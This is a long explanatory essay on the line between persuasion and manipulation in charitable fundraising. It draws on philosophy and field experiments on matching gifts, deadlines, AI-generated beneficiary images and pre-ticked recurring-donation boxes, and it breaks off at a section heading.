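# Where optimized persuasion becomes manipulation, as shown by experiments on charitable giving

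## Charitable giving experiments and the question of manipulation

In a charitable giving experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different requests for donations and compare what they give. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments for decades, partly to learn why people give at all and partly to help charities raise more. The results also bear on the ethical question of when persuasion becomes manipulation. Philosophers mostly study that question using invented cases, and the experiments add records of real decisions about money.

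In this section, a request is any message, conversation or web page that asks a person for a donation. Suppose a charity that hands out mosquito nets has three versions of a web page asking visitors for £10. The first says, truthfully, that £10 pays for two nets, including delivery. The second tries to make visitors feel guilty by saying, "Most people will close this page and forget these children." The third adds no words, but its box marked "make this a monthly gift" is already ticked, so a donor who leaves it alone will pay £10 every month.

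Few people would call the fact about nets manipulative, but many would say the box is, at least once they found the resulting charge on a bank statement. The guilt line is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists the guilt trip among tactics that people reasonably call manipulation, but adds that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. So whether the guilt line is manipulative depends partly on how wrong it is to close the page, which people also disagree about.

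### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing a choice by communication, and legitimate persuasion is persuasion that is not manipulation. To show how manipulation relates to other forms of influence, *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational argument all fit that definition. A thief who takes a wallet uses force. A robber who demands it at knifepoint uses coercion, because the victim still chooses but the threat is too serious for anyone to reasonably expect a refusal. A friend who explains what a malaria charity does with its money uses rational argument.

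Manipulation is influence that uses neither force nor threats, yet wrongs a person or misleads their decision-making. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts how the person reaches a decision. For example, a robber changes the consequences of refusing, whereas a pre-ticked box leaves every option in place but influences how the person chooses among them.

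Defining manipulation as any influence between argument and threat would include too much. People dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns show diseased lungs to smokers who already know the risks. Neither influence is an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether either is manipulation. A charity's photograph of a child under a net is a similar case. To be manipulative, an influence must have something wrong with it beyond not being an argument, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

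People disagree about which influences are manipulation (the identification question) and about when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). If an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people would call that manipulation and also think it justified. Someone who defined manipulation as "wrongful influence" could not describe this case, which is one reason few philosophers define it that way. The distinction matters for donations because a fundraiser may grant that the guilt line manipulates donors and reply that the nets save lives.

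Experiments help more with identifying manipulation than with evaluating it. Researchers can measure whether donors noticed the tick in the box, or believed something untrue when they paid. They can also measure how much the charity raised and how many donors asked for their money back, but experiments can't determine how much weight each of these deserves in the evaluation.

### Six criteria

A criterion, in what follows, is a proposed test for whether an influence is manipulation. Six of them cover most of what philosophers and critics of fundraising have had in mind:

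- False belief: an influence manipulates if it works by getting the person to believe something untrue.
- Hidden influence: it manipulates if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.
- Bypassed reason: it manipulates if it changes the choice without passing through the person's own weighing of reasons.
- Pressure: it manipulates if it makes refusal costly or unpleasant, though not so costly as to amount to coercion.
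- Exploited weakness: it manipulates if it plays on some supposed weakness of the person, such as loneliness or an inability to say no.
- Later judgment: it manipulates if the person, on learning how the choice came about, would not stand by it.

These criteria give different answers for the net charity. The guilt line doesn't hide its influence. Guilt trips and nagging are the standard objection to the hidden-influence view because their targets usually know exactly what is going on. The guilt line counts as manipulation under the pressure criterion, and some philosophers would add that it misleads if the guilt is out of proportion to anything the reader has done. The box doesn't pressure anyone. Its fault, if it has one, is that donors overlook it, and a donor who thinks she has given once also holds a false belief. Even the fact about nets could be manipulative, because a charity can mislead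 by choosing which true things to mention.

One response is to join criteria with an "or", as the philosopher Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Felicia Ackerman argued that no feature on the usual list is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Donors' later judgment works better as a check on the other criteria than as a definition, and refunds and cancelled payments provide some evidence of it.

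### How a giving experiment works

These experiments depend on random assignment. When a computer randomly chooses who sees which request, the groups are alike on average in wealth, kindness and everything else, so a difference in giving larger than chance would produce comes from the request. If a charity instead sent the guilt line to its most loyal supporters and the plain page to strangers, the guilt line would seem effective even if it had no effect on giving.

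Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested fundraising appeals on 2,888 online participants in Britain in the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Some participants had a text conversation with a professional canvasser who tried to raise money for Save the Children, and others talked to an AI system with the same aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, to show how much people would give with no appeal. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the neutral chat did (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence), and the AI system raised more than the canvassers.

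That difference in averages is the treatment effect, and it can conceal changes in how many people give and how much each donor gives. In an invented example, 200 of the 1,000 people who see the plain page give, and their gifts average £20. Of the 1,000 who see the guilt line, 250 give, and their gifts average £17.

| | Plain page | Guilt line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who give | 20% | 25% | +5 percentage points |
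| Average gift among donors | £20 | £17 | −£3 |
| Raised per person asked | £4.00 | £4.25 | +25 pence |

The guilt line brought in more donors and more money, but the average gift fell. This could happen without anyone giving less. If the 200 people who would have given anyway still gave £20 each, and 50 new donors gave £5 each, the average gift would be exactly £17. Economists therefore report the share of people who give (the extensive margin) separately from the amount donors give (the intensive margin). For the same reason, the safest single figure is the money raised per person asked, including those who gave nothing.

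The 50 newcomers in the table matter most to the question of manipulation. The experiment shows that the line produced about 50 extra donors, but researchers cannot tell them apart from the other 200, and the experiment did not measure whether they were glad to have given. To learn that, researchers need to track what donors do and say afterward, including refunds, unsubscribing, stated regret and later gifts.

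### Laboratory games and field experiments

Much of what economists believe about generosity comes from the dictator game. A researcher gives one player some money, and the player decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) surveys these experiments and reports that usually more than 60% of players pass something, and that the average transfer is about a fifth of the money.

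Levitt and List doubted that this generosity would survive outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, players know that a researcher is watching. In one experiment they cite, 46% of players gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did when the researcher could not tell who had given what (later experiments cast some doubt on that result). The stakes are also small. In another experiment, raising the pot from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% of the money to 20%. People who volunteer for experiments may also be unusually keen to cooperate.

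In *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, Benz and Meier (2008) compared how the same people gave in an experiment and in ordinary life. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich filled in a form at home, choosing whether to give 7 francs to one student fund and 5 francs to another. Benz and Meier had records of these choices, and asked some of the students in class to divide 12 francs between themselves and the same two funds. Students who had refused both funds in each of the previous four semesters gave away about 65% of the money in class. This figure is rough, because there were only about eleven such students and the form allowed only fixed sums, while the classroom experiment allowed any amount. Students who gave more in class tended to give more at home, but the correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

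In other comparisons, games predicted real behavior less well. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had people play a series of these games and then offered them real chances to give or help outside the laboratory. Their choices in the games predicted almost nothing about what they did outside. Across the published comparisons, the average correlation between behavior in the games and in the field is 0.14, according to Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. In their own experiments, they paid students €15 in small notes and coins, and a collector with a charity bucket then met each student in the square outside. A basic dictator game predicted these donations poorly, but it predicted them much better once the recipient was in real need, the player had earned the money and the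 request was made face to face.

A field experiment avoids most of these troubles by randomizing requests among real donors in their ordinary setting. It can also overturn confident predictions. In *No Substitute for the Real Thing*, both economic theory and a panel of experts predicted that donors would respond well to an appeal crediting them with the matching money their gift unlocked. In a field experiment with a charity's past donors, the appeal did significantly worse, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. Some laboratory findings do hold up in the field, however. People give more when a sponsor adds to their gift than when the sponsor refunds part of it, even when the cost to them is the same. A 2025 meta-analysis by Clochard, Imai and colleagues found that this difference shrinks in the field but persists.

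A treatment effect from an online study can still be informative. If being watched makes everyone more generous, donations rise in both the treatment and control groups, and the difference between them may remain. The difference may also shrink, because people who already give most of their bonus can give little more in response to a guilt appeal.

Any single experiment deserves caution, wherever it took place. One much-cited finding in Levitt and List's survey is that a picture of two eyes on the screen raised the share of dictator-game players who gave anything from 55% to 88%. This effect has not replicated reliably. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes an audit of the field led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam, which found that fewer than 1% of publications on giving repeat an earlier study, and about 60% of those that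 do reach the original conclusion. The techniques that replicate include asking people directly, especially face to face.

### What donations can reveal about manipulation

Donating costs money, unlike stating an opinion on a survey. Donors also get no product in return, which makes the effects of persuasion easier to isolate. When a salesman persuades a customer to buy a toaster, her later satisfaction depends on the toaster as well as on the sales pitch. Researchers can also observe refusals, because they know whom they asked.

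The most useful feature of charitable giving experiments is that a third party benefits. When a swindler tricks a pensioner, the theft is enough to explain the outrage, but if a charity uses the same trick and buys bed nets with the money, any remaining objection has to be about what happened to the donor's decision.

The same features can make the results misleading. Hardly anyone regrets giving away 40 pence, so a technique that would cause misery at £500 may look harmless in an experiment with a £1 bonus. Donors are also more inclined to forgive the technique when the cause is good. Paid participants have agreed in advance to sit through the request, whereas people on the street can keep walking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

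Nor is it quite true that the donor gets nothing. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, gave the standard account of "warm glow", the pleasure a person takes in the act of giving, as distinct from concern for the recipient. One common way to write the idea down is

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where U is the donor's satisfaction, x the money she keeps, G the total that reaches the cause and g her own gift. The weight α measures concern for the cause, and β measures warm glow. If β is zero, she does not care whose money bought the nets. Take a pound from her and give it to the charity, and she will cut her own gift by exactly a pound, an effect that economists call complete crowd-out. If β is positive she cuts it by less, because the pound someone else sent gave her no glow.

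Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, used crowd-out to separate concern for the recipient from warm glow. They paired each participant with a child whose house had burned, and the Red Cross spent the participant's gift on books for that child. Only the researchers also paid for books, and they varied their contribution. Crowd-out was 97% when that contribution was low and 82% when it was high. From these and related measurements, they estimated that warm glow carried, on average, less than a twentieth of the weight of concern for the child. About 9% of participants gave for warm glow alone. Giving books to one named child favours concern for the recipient, and the researchers do not extend the result to every charity.

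Warm glow complicates the criteria because a page that promises "you'll feel good about this" appeals to a feeling, but the promise may be true and the donor may want the feeling. However, Andreoni lists guilt and social pressure alongside warm glow as motives for giving, and £10 given to relieve guilt looks the same in the data as £10 given for pleasure.

This becomes more pressing when messages are chosen by score. An optimized request is one that people or a machine have chosen or adjusted because it does best on a measured outcome. For example, a charity might test two letters on a few thousand supporters and mail the one that does better to the rest. AI makes it easy to produce messages for such tests. In the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written by language models raised slightly more than appeals written by people, and used more emotional and moral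 language. If the outcome is money raised, the fact about nets, the guilt line and the ticked box are all judged only by how much they bring in, and any of them may be selected.

The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that a person manipulates by choosing a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. By that standard, a charity that picked the true sentence about nets only because it scored highest would be manipulating its donors. That seems too strict, since the charity's motives don't make a donor who reads something true and relevant any less informed. However, the charity would have sent the box just as readily if the box had scored higher.

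## False beliefs about matches, deadlines and beneficiaries

Many philosophers think of manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1980 Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would presumably want. Inventing a flood to raise money meets both conditions, but we can object to it as a lie without a theory of manipulation. The trickery criterion is more useful when a fundraiser misleads people without lying.

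In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, her beliefs are true, and she attends only to those relevant to the decision she is making. Her strongest desire is to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most. Manipulating her means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Lying does this to beliefs, and so does leaving out a relevant fact. One of Noggle's examples is a charity scam that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the fundraisers.

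The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two other versions. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the target typically falls short of the ideal in a way that is against her own interests. Barnhill's addition fits swindles better than charity, since a donor who gives £10 because of a false belief might feel pleased about it for years and never miss the money.

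The trickery criterion doesn't rule out appeals to emotion. Noggle concludes that describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulation when the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight it morally deserves. By the same reasoning, a photograph of a child under a mosquito net is acceptable if the sadness it causes is in proportion to the harm malaria does.

### Whose standard counts

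Philosophers who accept the trickery criterion disagree about how to judge whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle judges it by the influencer's own view. He compares manipulation to lying, since a person who sincerely says that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. He also argues that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it, and that people generally know whether they are trying to lead someone astray. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which an influence is manipulative if the belief or reason it produces really is faulty, whatever the influencer thought.

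Suppose a wealthy supporter tells the net charity that he will only match other people's gifts, though he has privately decided to give the full amount regardless. The charity's fundraiser repeats the promise in good faith. By Noggle's standard, the fundraiser has not manipulated anyone, though the supporter may have. She has manipulated her readers by the objective standard, because they now falsely believe that their gifts will increase his.

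Noggle's standard seems right for deciding whether to blame the fundraiser. It is less useful for checking a letter before it goes out, since he admits that outsiders can rarely tell what an influencer believed. Researchers can, however, compare what donors believe with what is true. The objective standard also applies to letters that a computer program picked by score, where no one formed a view about whether they mislead.

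### What a match does to giving

In a matching campaign, a large donor (the lead donor) promises to add money for each gift others make, usually up to a limit. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports a field experiment that tested such a promise with a liberal American nonprofit that works on civil liberties. In August 2005 the nonprofit mailed a four-page letter to 50,083 previous donors. A randomly chosen third received the ordinary letter. The others received the same letter with an added paragraph and a reply card announcing that a "concerned fellow member" would match their gift. Karlan and List randomly set the match at $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given.

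| Match offered | Share who gave | Average gift among donors | Raised per letter, excluding match money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $45.54 | $0.81 |
| $1 per $1 | 2.1% | $45.14 | $0.94 |
| $2 per $1 | 2.3% | $45.34 | $1.03 |
| $3 per $1 | 2.3% | $41.25 | $0.94 |

On average, letters with a match offer raised 19% more than the ordinary letter, almost entirely because more people gave. The larger matches did no better than the $1 match, since the differences among the three were no bigger than chance would produce. This contradicted the advice in fundraising handbooks that a richer match is more attractive. Changing the lead donor's limit from $25,000 to $100,000 also made no difference. The match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that George W. Bush had won in 2004 and had little effect elsewhere.

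Oddly, tripling the match money made no difference. If donors were working out how much good each dollar would do, a $3 match should have looked like a bargain, although Karlan and List point out that economic theory doesn't necessarily predict that they would give more. They suggest other reasons a match might work. A large gift from someone else may reassure people that the charity is sound, or they may take the offer as a sign that this is an important time to give. Some donors may also see the match as a marketing trick, in which case it would do nothing or even harm the charity's reputation.

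### A match that adds no money

The matches in Karlan and List's experiment were real because the lead donors had made their gifts conditional on what others gave. Many other matches are not conditional in this way. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, guesses that many people who fund matches would give the money anyway and agree to call it a match for marketing purposes.

Suppose the net charity writes, "A generous supporter has put up £50,000 to match your gifts. Every pound you give this month will be matched." The supporter would have given the £50,000 whatever happened. For each pound that arrives, the bookkeeper moves a pound of the supporter's money into a column headed "matched", then moves the rest at the end of the month. Each sentence in the letter is true, at least until gifts pass £50,000.

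Now consider a reader deciding whether to give £10. The table shows how much the charity would raise with and without her gift.

| Situation | Total without her £10 | Total with her £10 | Her gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes: the supporter pays only what others match, and others give £30,000 | £60,000 | £60,020 | £20 |
| What is true: the supporter pays £50,000 regardless, and others give £30,000 | £80,000 | £80,010 | £10 |
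| An honest match that runs out: the supporter pays only what others match, and others give £60,000 | £110,000 | £110,010 | £10 |

At £5 a net, she thinks her donation will buy four nets, but it will buy two. The last row shows that even a real match can mislead donors if the charity keeps advertising it after other donors have used it up.

Kuhn's online survey of about 60 people suggests that this false belief is common, although his respondents were whoever he could easily reach. He asked how much extra a charity would receive from a $10 gift with and without a match. About 38 of 57 thought the match fully doubled the gift, and the rest split evenly between thinking it added something and thinking it added nothing. He also asked how they would feel on learning that the match money would have gone to the charity regardless, a question he calls very leading. On a five-point scale of feeling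 deceived, 21 of 58 chose one of the two highest points, and 11 chose "not at all deceived".

It is harder to show that the false belief makes people give. If donors respond to a match because a wealthy person's support reassures them, they are responding to something true, since that person did give £50,000. Karlan and List's finding about larger matches fits this explanation. But Gee and Schreck put people into small groups and offered the charity a bonus if enough members donated, and people were more likely to give when they thought their own gift would be needed to secure the bonus. Both motives probably matter, in which case only some of the money from an illusory match depends on the false belief.

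Noggle's version of the criterion avoids this uncertainty because it defines manipulation by what the fundraiser attempts. A fundraiser who knows the matching money will be given anyway, and words the letter so that readers will think otherwise, has manipulated them even if they give for some other reason. Many fundraisers go further and write "double your impact". GiveWell points out that this is true only if the lead donor would not otherwise have given to the charity, so it is false when the match is illusory.

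The phrase "double your impact" is odd even when the match is real. If a £10 gift unlocks another £10, the small donor and the lead donor can each claim to have caused £20 to reach the charity, though it has received only £20 in total. A match may also lead a donor to abandon a charity she thinks is better. GiveWell has advised donors to ignore matches and support whichever charity does the most good, although it later announced that it would run more matching campaigns itself.

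FarmKind, a fundraising platform for farmed-animal charities, adds a bonus to donors' gifts from a fund that other people have already paid into. In *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) objected to this and called for a norm against donation matching among organizations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. In *My reflections on 5 criticisms of FarmKind's bonus system*, FarmKind conceded that a gift doesn't immediately increase the total going to charity, because the money in the fund would go to charity regardless, but argued that donations indirectly lead to further donations. That may well be so, but a donor who sees a bonus next to her gift is unlikely to be thinking of this indirect effect.

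Illusory matches can also distort research. In their meta-analysis of matches and refunds, Clochard and colleagues pooled 137 estimates, from 26 papers, of how giving responds to its price, which is what a donor spends to get one dollar to the charity. A one-for-one match cuts that price from $1 to 50 cents. They measure the response as an elasticity. Where a paper does not report one, they divide the proportional change in giving by the change in price. For matches, the average elasticity of the total that charities receive is −2.44. That total includes the match money, which makes the response look stronger than it is. By their formula, a one-for-one match that did not increase donors' own gifts would still score −2, because the charity's receipts would double.

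If the match money was coming anyway, only the amount that donors themselves pay matters. Across matches and refunds together, the price elasticity of what donors pay before any refund is about −0.50, or −0.29 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish stronger results. At these elasticities, halving the price of giving would raise donors' payments by about 25%, or 14% with the correction.

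An honest alternative is to announce the large gift as seed money: "A supporter has given us £50,000. Help us raise the rest." List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested such announcements in letters to 3,000 households on behalf of a university. Contributions rose nearly sixfold when the university said it already had 67% of the money it needed instead of 10%, and both the share of households giving and the average gift went up. An experiment by Rondeau and List with 3,000 Sierra Club supporters, which Karlan and List describe, compared seed money directly with matching. Seed money worked well and a one-for-one match less well, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which is better. Lake reports that replications have supported the idea behind seed money, that people give more when their gift is more likely to push a campaign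 past its target.

A charity whose lead donor will give regardless probably loses little by saying so. In their review of matching experiments, Epperson and Reif (2019) also treat announcing a lead gift as an alternative use of the same money. A charity deciding whether a match is worth running should compare it both with this announcement and with a letter that mentions no large gift.

### Choosing which truths to tell

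A request can also mislead by omission. Every request leaves out most facts, so omission alone can't make it manipulative. By Noggle's standard, an omission is manipulative if the fundraiser thinks the missing fact is relevant to the donor's decision and leaves it out for that reason.

Suppose the net charity has measured malaria in ten villages, and cases fell by half in one and hardly changed in the other nine. A page that describes only the successful village misleads its readers, even if every sentence on it is true. A page that omits the director's salary is harder to judge. Lake reports that donors give more when overhead costs are lower, so many of them evidently consider overheads relevant. A fundraiser may sincerely think these donors are mistaken, because a charity with high overheads can still do more good per pound than one with low overheads. If she omits the salary because she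 thinks it would confuse people, Noggle would not call this manipulation, but someone who thinks donors should decide for themselves what is relevant would.

Accurate evidence doesn't necessarily raise more money. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) reports an experiment with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity, which mailed past supporters a letter telling the story of one person it had helped. Some letters also included scientific evidence that the program worked. On average, the evidence made no difference to giving. Among recent donors, however, those who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small gifts gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about results, and that the evidence may have dampened the story's emotional effect on small donors.

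Differences between subgroups often fail to replicate, but suppose this one is real. A charity that chose letters by the money they raised would send the evidence to its large donors and withhold it from its small ones. No letter would contain a false statement, but the charity would be withholding information from some people because it made them less willing to give, while treating the same information as a good reason for others to give. That seems to fit the trickery criterion, even though small donors may form an accurate picture of the program from the shorter letter.

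### Deadlines

A deadline implies that something will change when it passes. Sometimes something will, as when a tax year ends or a lead donor will withdraw an offer at midnight. If nothing will change, "give before midnight" creates a false belief, just as an illusory match does. A countdown clock that restarts whenever someone reloads the page creates the same false belief, even without any text.

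Charities often combine matches with deadlines. The reply card in Karlan and List's experiment was headed "Now is the time to give!" and urged readers not to lose the match. Kuhn thinks matches work mainly through urgency and the example of another donor's gift, rather than the extra money. If he is right, a charity might get much of the benefit of a match by inventing a deadline, without any money from a lead donor.

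The direct evidence that deadlines increase giving is weaker than their popularity with fundraisers suggests. In *Now or Never!*, Damgaard and Gravert (2017) varied the length of the deadline in two field experiments and found that a shorter one did not increase giving. Most people who gave did so soon after the request, whatever the deadline. The experiments did not test whether a false claim about the last few hours of a campaign brings in money.

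A false deadline may also harm a donor by leaving her less informed when she decides. If she thinks she has ten minutes left, she will not look up the charity, compare it with another or ask her husband, and the fundraiser who invented the deadline caused that too. A real deadline hurries her just as much, but she is right to believe that time is short.

### Pictures of people who do not exist

Charities have long used staged photographs and stock images, and AI now lets them produce a realistic picture of a suffering child in seconds. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher in Antwerp, had collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty that individuals and aid organizations had used in social media campaigns. The United Nations took down a video containing AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence in war after the newspaper asked about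 it. Plan International, a children's charity, had used AI images in a 2023 campaign against child marriage. It said this was to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls, but that it had since advised its staff against using AI to depict individual children.

Depending on how the charity presents such a picture, a donor may believe that this particular child exists, that her money will help this child, or only that many children live like this. An unlabeled, realistic image encourages the first belief, which is false. A caption such as "Amina needs your help" encourages the second as well. The third may be entirely true, and a charity could defend its picture as an illustration of it. But unlike a drawing, the picture can be mistaken for a photograph, and causing that mistake is manipulative under the trickery criterion.

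Plan International's concern for privacy is serious, since a child in distress can't meaningfully agree to appear in an advertisement. It justifies using a synthetic image but not hiding that the image is synthetic, because a labelled synthetic image protects the real girls just as well. Labels may reduce donations, though. *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) found that people said they were less willing to donate when they knew that the child's face in an advertisement was AI-generated, but stated intentions are a poor guide to real gifts.

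A fall in donations would not prove that the false belief had led people to give. Some people dislike AI images wherever they see them, and others may wonder why a charity working with thousands of children has no photograph of one. An experiment could separate these reasons by comparing a labeled AI image with a labeled photograph of an actor. Neither would show a real beneficiary, so any difference in giving would come from people's reaction to AI.

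Synthetic pictures of children raise a separate issue about emotion. A charity can adjust the child's age, expression and injuries to raise as much money as possible, and no real child's condition limits how miserable the child looks. By Noggle's standard, labeling the picture as synthetic would not excuse the charity if it knew the picture was exaggerated, because donors would still be responding to worse suffering than the charity had found.

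### Pressure without false belief

The trickery criterion explains what is wrong with an illusory match, a fake deadline and an unlabeled synthetic child. It does not explain as well what is wrong with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people also call manipulation. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. Mark is plainly manipulating her, but he may not be trying to give her a false belief or an unreasonable emotion. If he means the threat, her alarm is reasonable, and so is her decision to eat the lunch.

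Noggle partly answers this with the example of Hansel, who sulks about where to have dinner when it is Gretel's turn to choose. Gretel already knows what Hansel wants, so he is sulking to make his preference count for more in her decision than it should, which Noggle regards as moving a lever. The net charity's guilt line is manipulative for the same reason if the charity intends readers to feel more guilt than closing a web page deserves. A fundraiser who thinks the guilt is deserved would not be manipulating anyone by Noggle's standard, though she might be by an objective one.

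An account of manipulation based on false beliefs doesn't cover a collector who stands on the doorstep and politely repeats his request until the householder pays. She knows who he is, what the charity does and why he is still there. She may also be right that ending the visit is worth £10 to her.

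## Pre-ticked boxes, suggested amounts and hidden influence

A donor knows that the collector on her doorstep is trying to influence her. With the net charity's pre-ticked box, nobody presses her, and she may not learn that the page influenced her until a second £10 leaves her account. Critics object to such boxes because donors don't notice the influence, and some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence.

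*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It counts an influence as hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Whoever exerts the influence must also intend to hide it, so a web designer who leaves a box ticked by mistake has not manipulated anyone. Manipulators usually hide their influence by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as limited attention.

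On this view, awareness matters because it gives people some control. A donor who knows that a charity is trying to influence her can discount the appeal, argue with it or go along with it. If she doesn't know, she can do none of these, and the decision is partly someone else's. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) write in *Online Manipulation* that people feel used when they are coerced but played when they are manipulated.

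This criterion covers some cases that the trickery criterion misses. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a person who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking. Her friends post true articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. She has no false beliefs and agrees that she shouldn't drink, but Susser and colleagues say her friends manipulated her because they influenced her without her knowledge. That verdict seems harsh, since her friends only showed her relevant facts. The criterion would also make the true sentence about nets manipulative if the charity disguised its reason for showing it.

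The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that an influence can be open without such an explanation, because people can rely on sound assumptions about it. A smoker can guess that health officials want to put her off smoking and are using disgust to do it. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive smokers toward drink, her assumption would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

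This answer helps with the pre-ticked box. A donor who read every line on the screen would find the wording, so in one sense she could easily have become aware of it. But people who type £10 into a form normally assume they are paying £10 once. A charity that ticks the box for them and relies on this assumption is hiding its influence, even though the terms are on the page.

### Open guilt and hidden intentions

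Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence. The standard objection is that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative even when they are open. They reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. They argue that the target has been coerced if he can't resist it, and persuaded by bad reasons if he can resist but gives in anyway. They suspect that many supposed cases of open manipulation are failed attempts at hidden manipulation.

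Their argument does not adequately address the case of a householder who pays £10 to end a collector's visit. She could have refused, so the collector did not coerce her, and wanting him to leave is not obviously a bad reason to pay.

Another reply is that the hidden element must be the influencer's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this to Radim Belohrad, who says manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who says they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Suppose the net charity mails a "supporter survey" whose answers it doesn't plan to read. The survey's only purpose is to put people in a generous mood before the last question, which asks for £10. The recipient knows that the charity is asking her questions but not why.

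This reply works for the survey but not for nagging. As the encyclopedia points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it. A charity that uses the guilt line is equally open about wanting £10, and could not plausibly deny it.

Hiding an influence therefore doesn't seem necessary for manipulation, but it may be sufficient. Alan Strudler suggested that a method is manipulative if it changes someone's behavior only because she is unaware of how it works. His version is narrower than Susser and colleagues' definition, since it leaves out hidden influences that would have worked just as well in the open. Researchers could test whether an influence meets his condition by telling people about it and seeing whether it still works.

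### Weekly donations in the 2020 election

The best evidence on pre-ticked boxes comes from political fundraising. In the summer of 2020, several US Republican campaigns had a pre-ticked box on their websites that repeated a donation every month unless the donor unticked it. In September and October, some changed the box so that the donation repeated every week until election day.

*Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 large campaigns, eight of which made this change. The other eight kept a monthly box throughout, ticked on some sites and unticked on others. The data covered 14.8 million donations from 2.6 million donors, who gave an average of $278 each. Campaigns have to report donors' names and addresses, so the researchers could look for people who gave the same amount exactly seven days apart. They used archived copies of the websites to work out when each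 box changed.

The campaigns chose when to switch, so this is a natural experiment, not a randomized one. Posner and colleagues compared changes over time between campaigns, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if weekly giving rises by 8 percentage points at a campaign that adds the weekly box and by 1 point over the same days at a campaign that doesn't, the approaching election presumably explains the shared 1 point and the box explains the other 7. The eight campaigns switched on different dates, so a single piece of news is unlikely to explain all the increases.

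In the campaigns that switched, the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the change to 10.1% in the week after. By election day, the weekly box had brought in an estimated $43.5 million, or 10.6% of everything these campaigns received after adding it. That figure excludes the first payment in each series, which the donor made deliberately. The box also led donors to request and receive an estimated $2.9 million in extra refunds.

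The box had no detectable effect on other donations. Posner and colleagues found little sign that donors made smaller first payments or gave less often in other ways, as some probably would have done if they had chosen to spread their giving over several weeks. Refunds of one-off donations did not increase, so the rise in refunds doesn't reflect general disappointment with the candidates. The simplest explanation is that many donors didn't know they had signed up for recurring donations.

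The pre-ticked box had more effect on people who had given less than $200 in total and on people who had never started a weekly series of donations. Among people who had started one, the effect faded and was indistinguishable from zero by the fourth week. They may have learned to look for the tick, but people who already give every week also have less reason to start a second series.

The comparison is valid only if giving would have followed the same trend in both groups had no one changed a box. That might not hold if, for instance, a campaign switched because its donations were falling. The results held when the researchers allowed for each candidate's chances of winning and when they left out the presidential campaign. The $43.5 million is the effect of replacing a ticked monthly box with a ticked weekly one, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the campaigns had left the box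 unticked.

These were political gifts, so charities should be careful about applying the figures to their own appeals. Supporters in the last weeks of an election may be unusually willing to give repeatedly. On the other hand, the weekly payments stopped on election day, whereas the net charity's monthly payments would continue until the donor noticed them.

### Why refunds miss most mistakes

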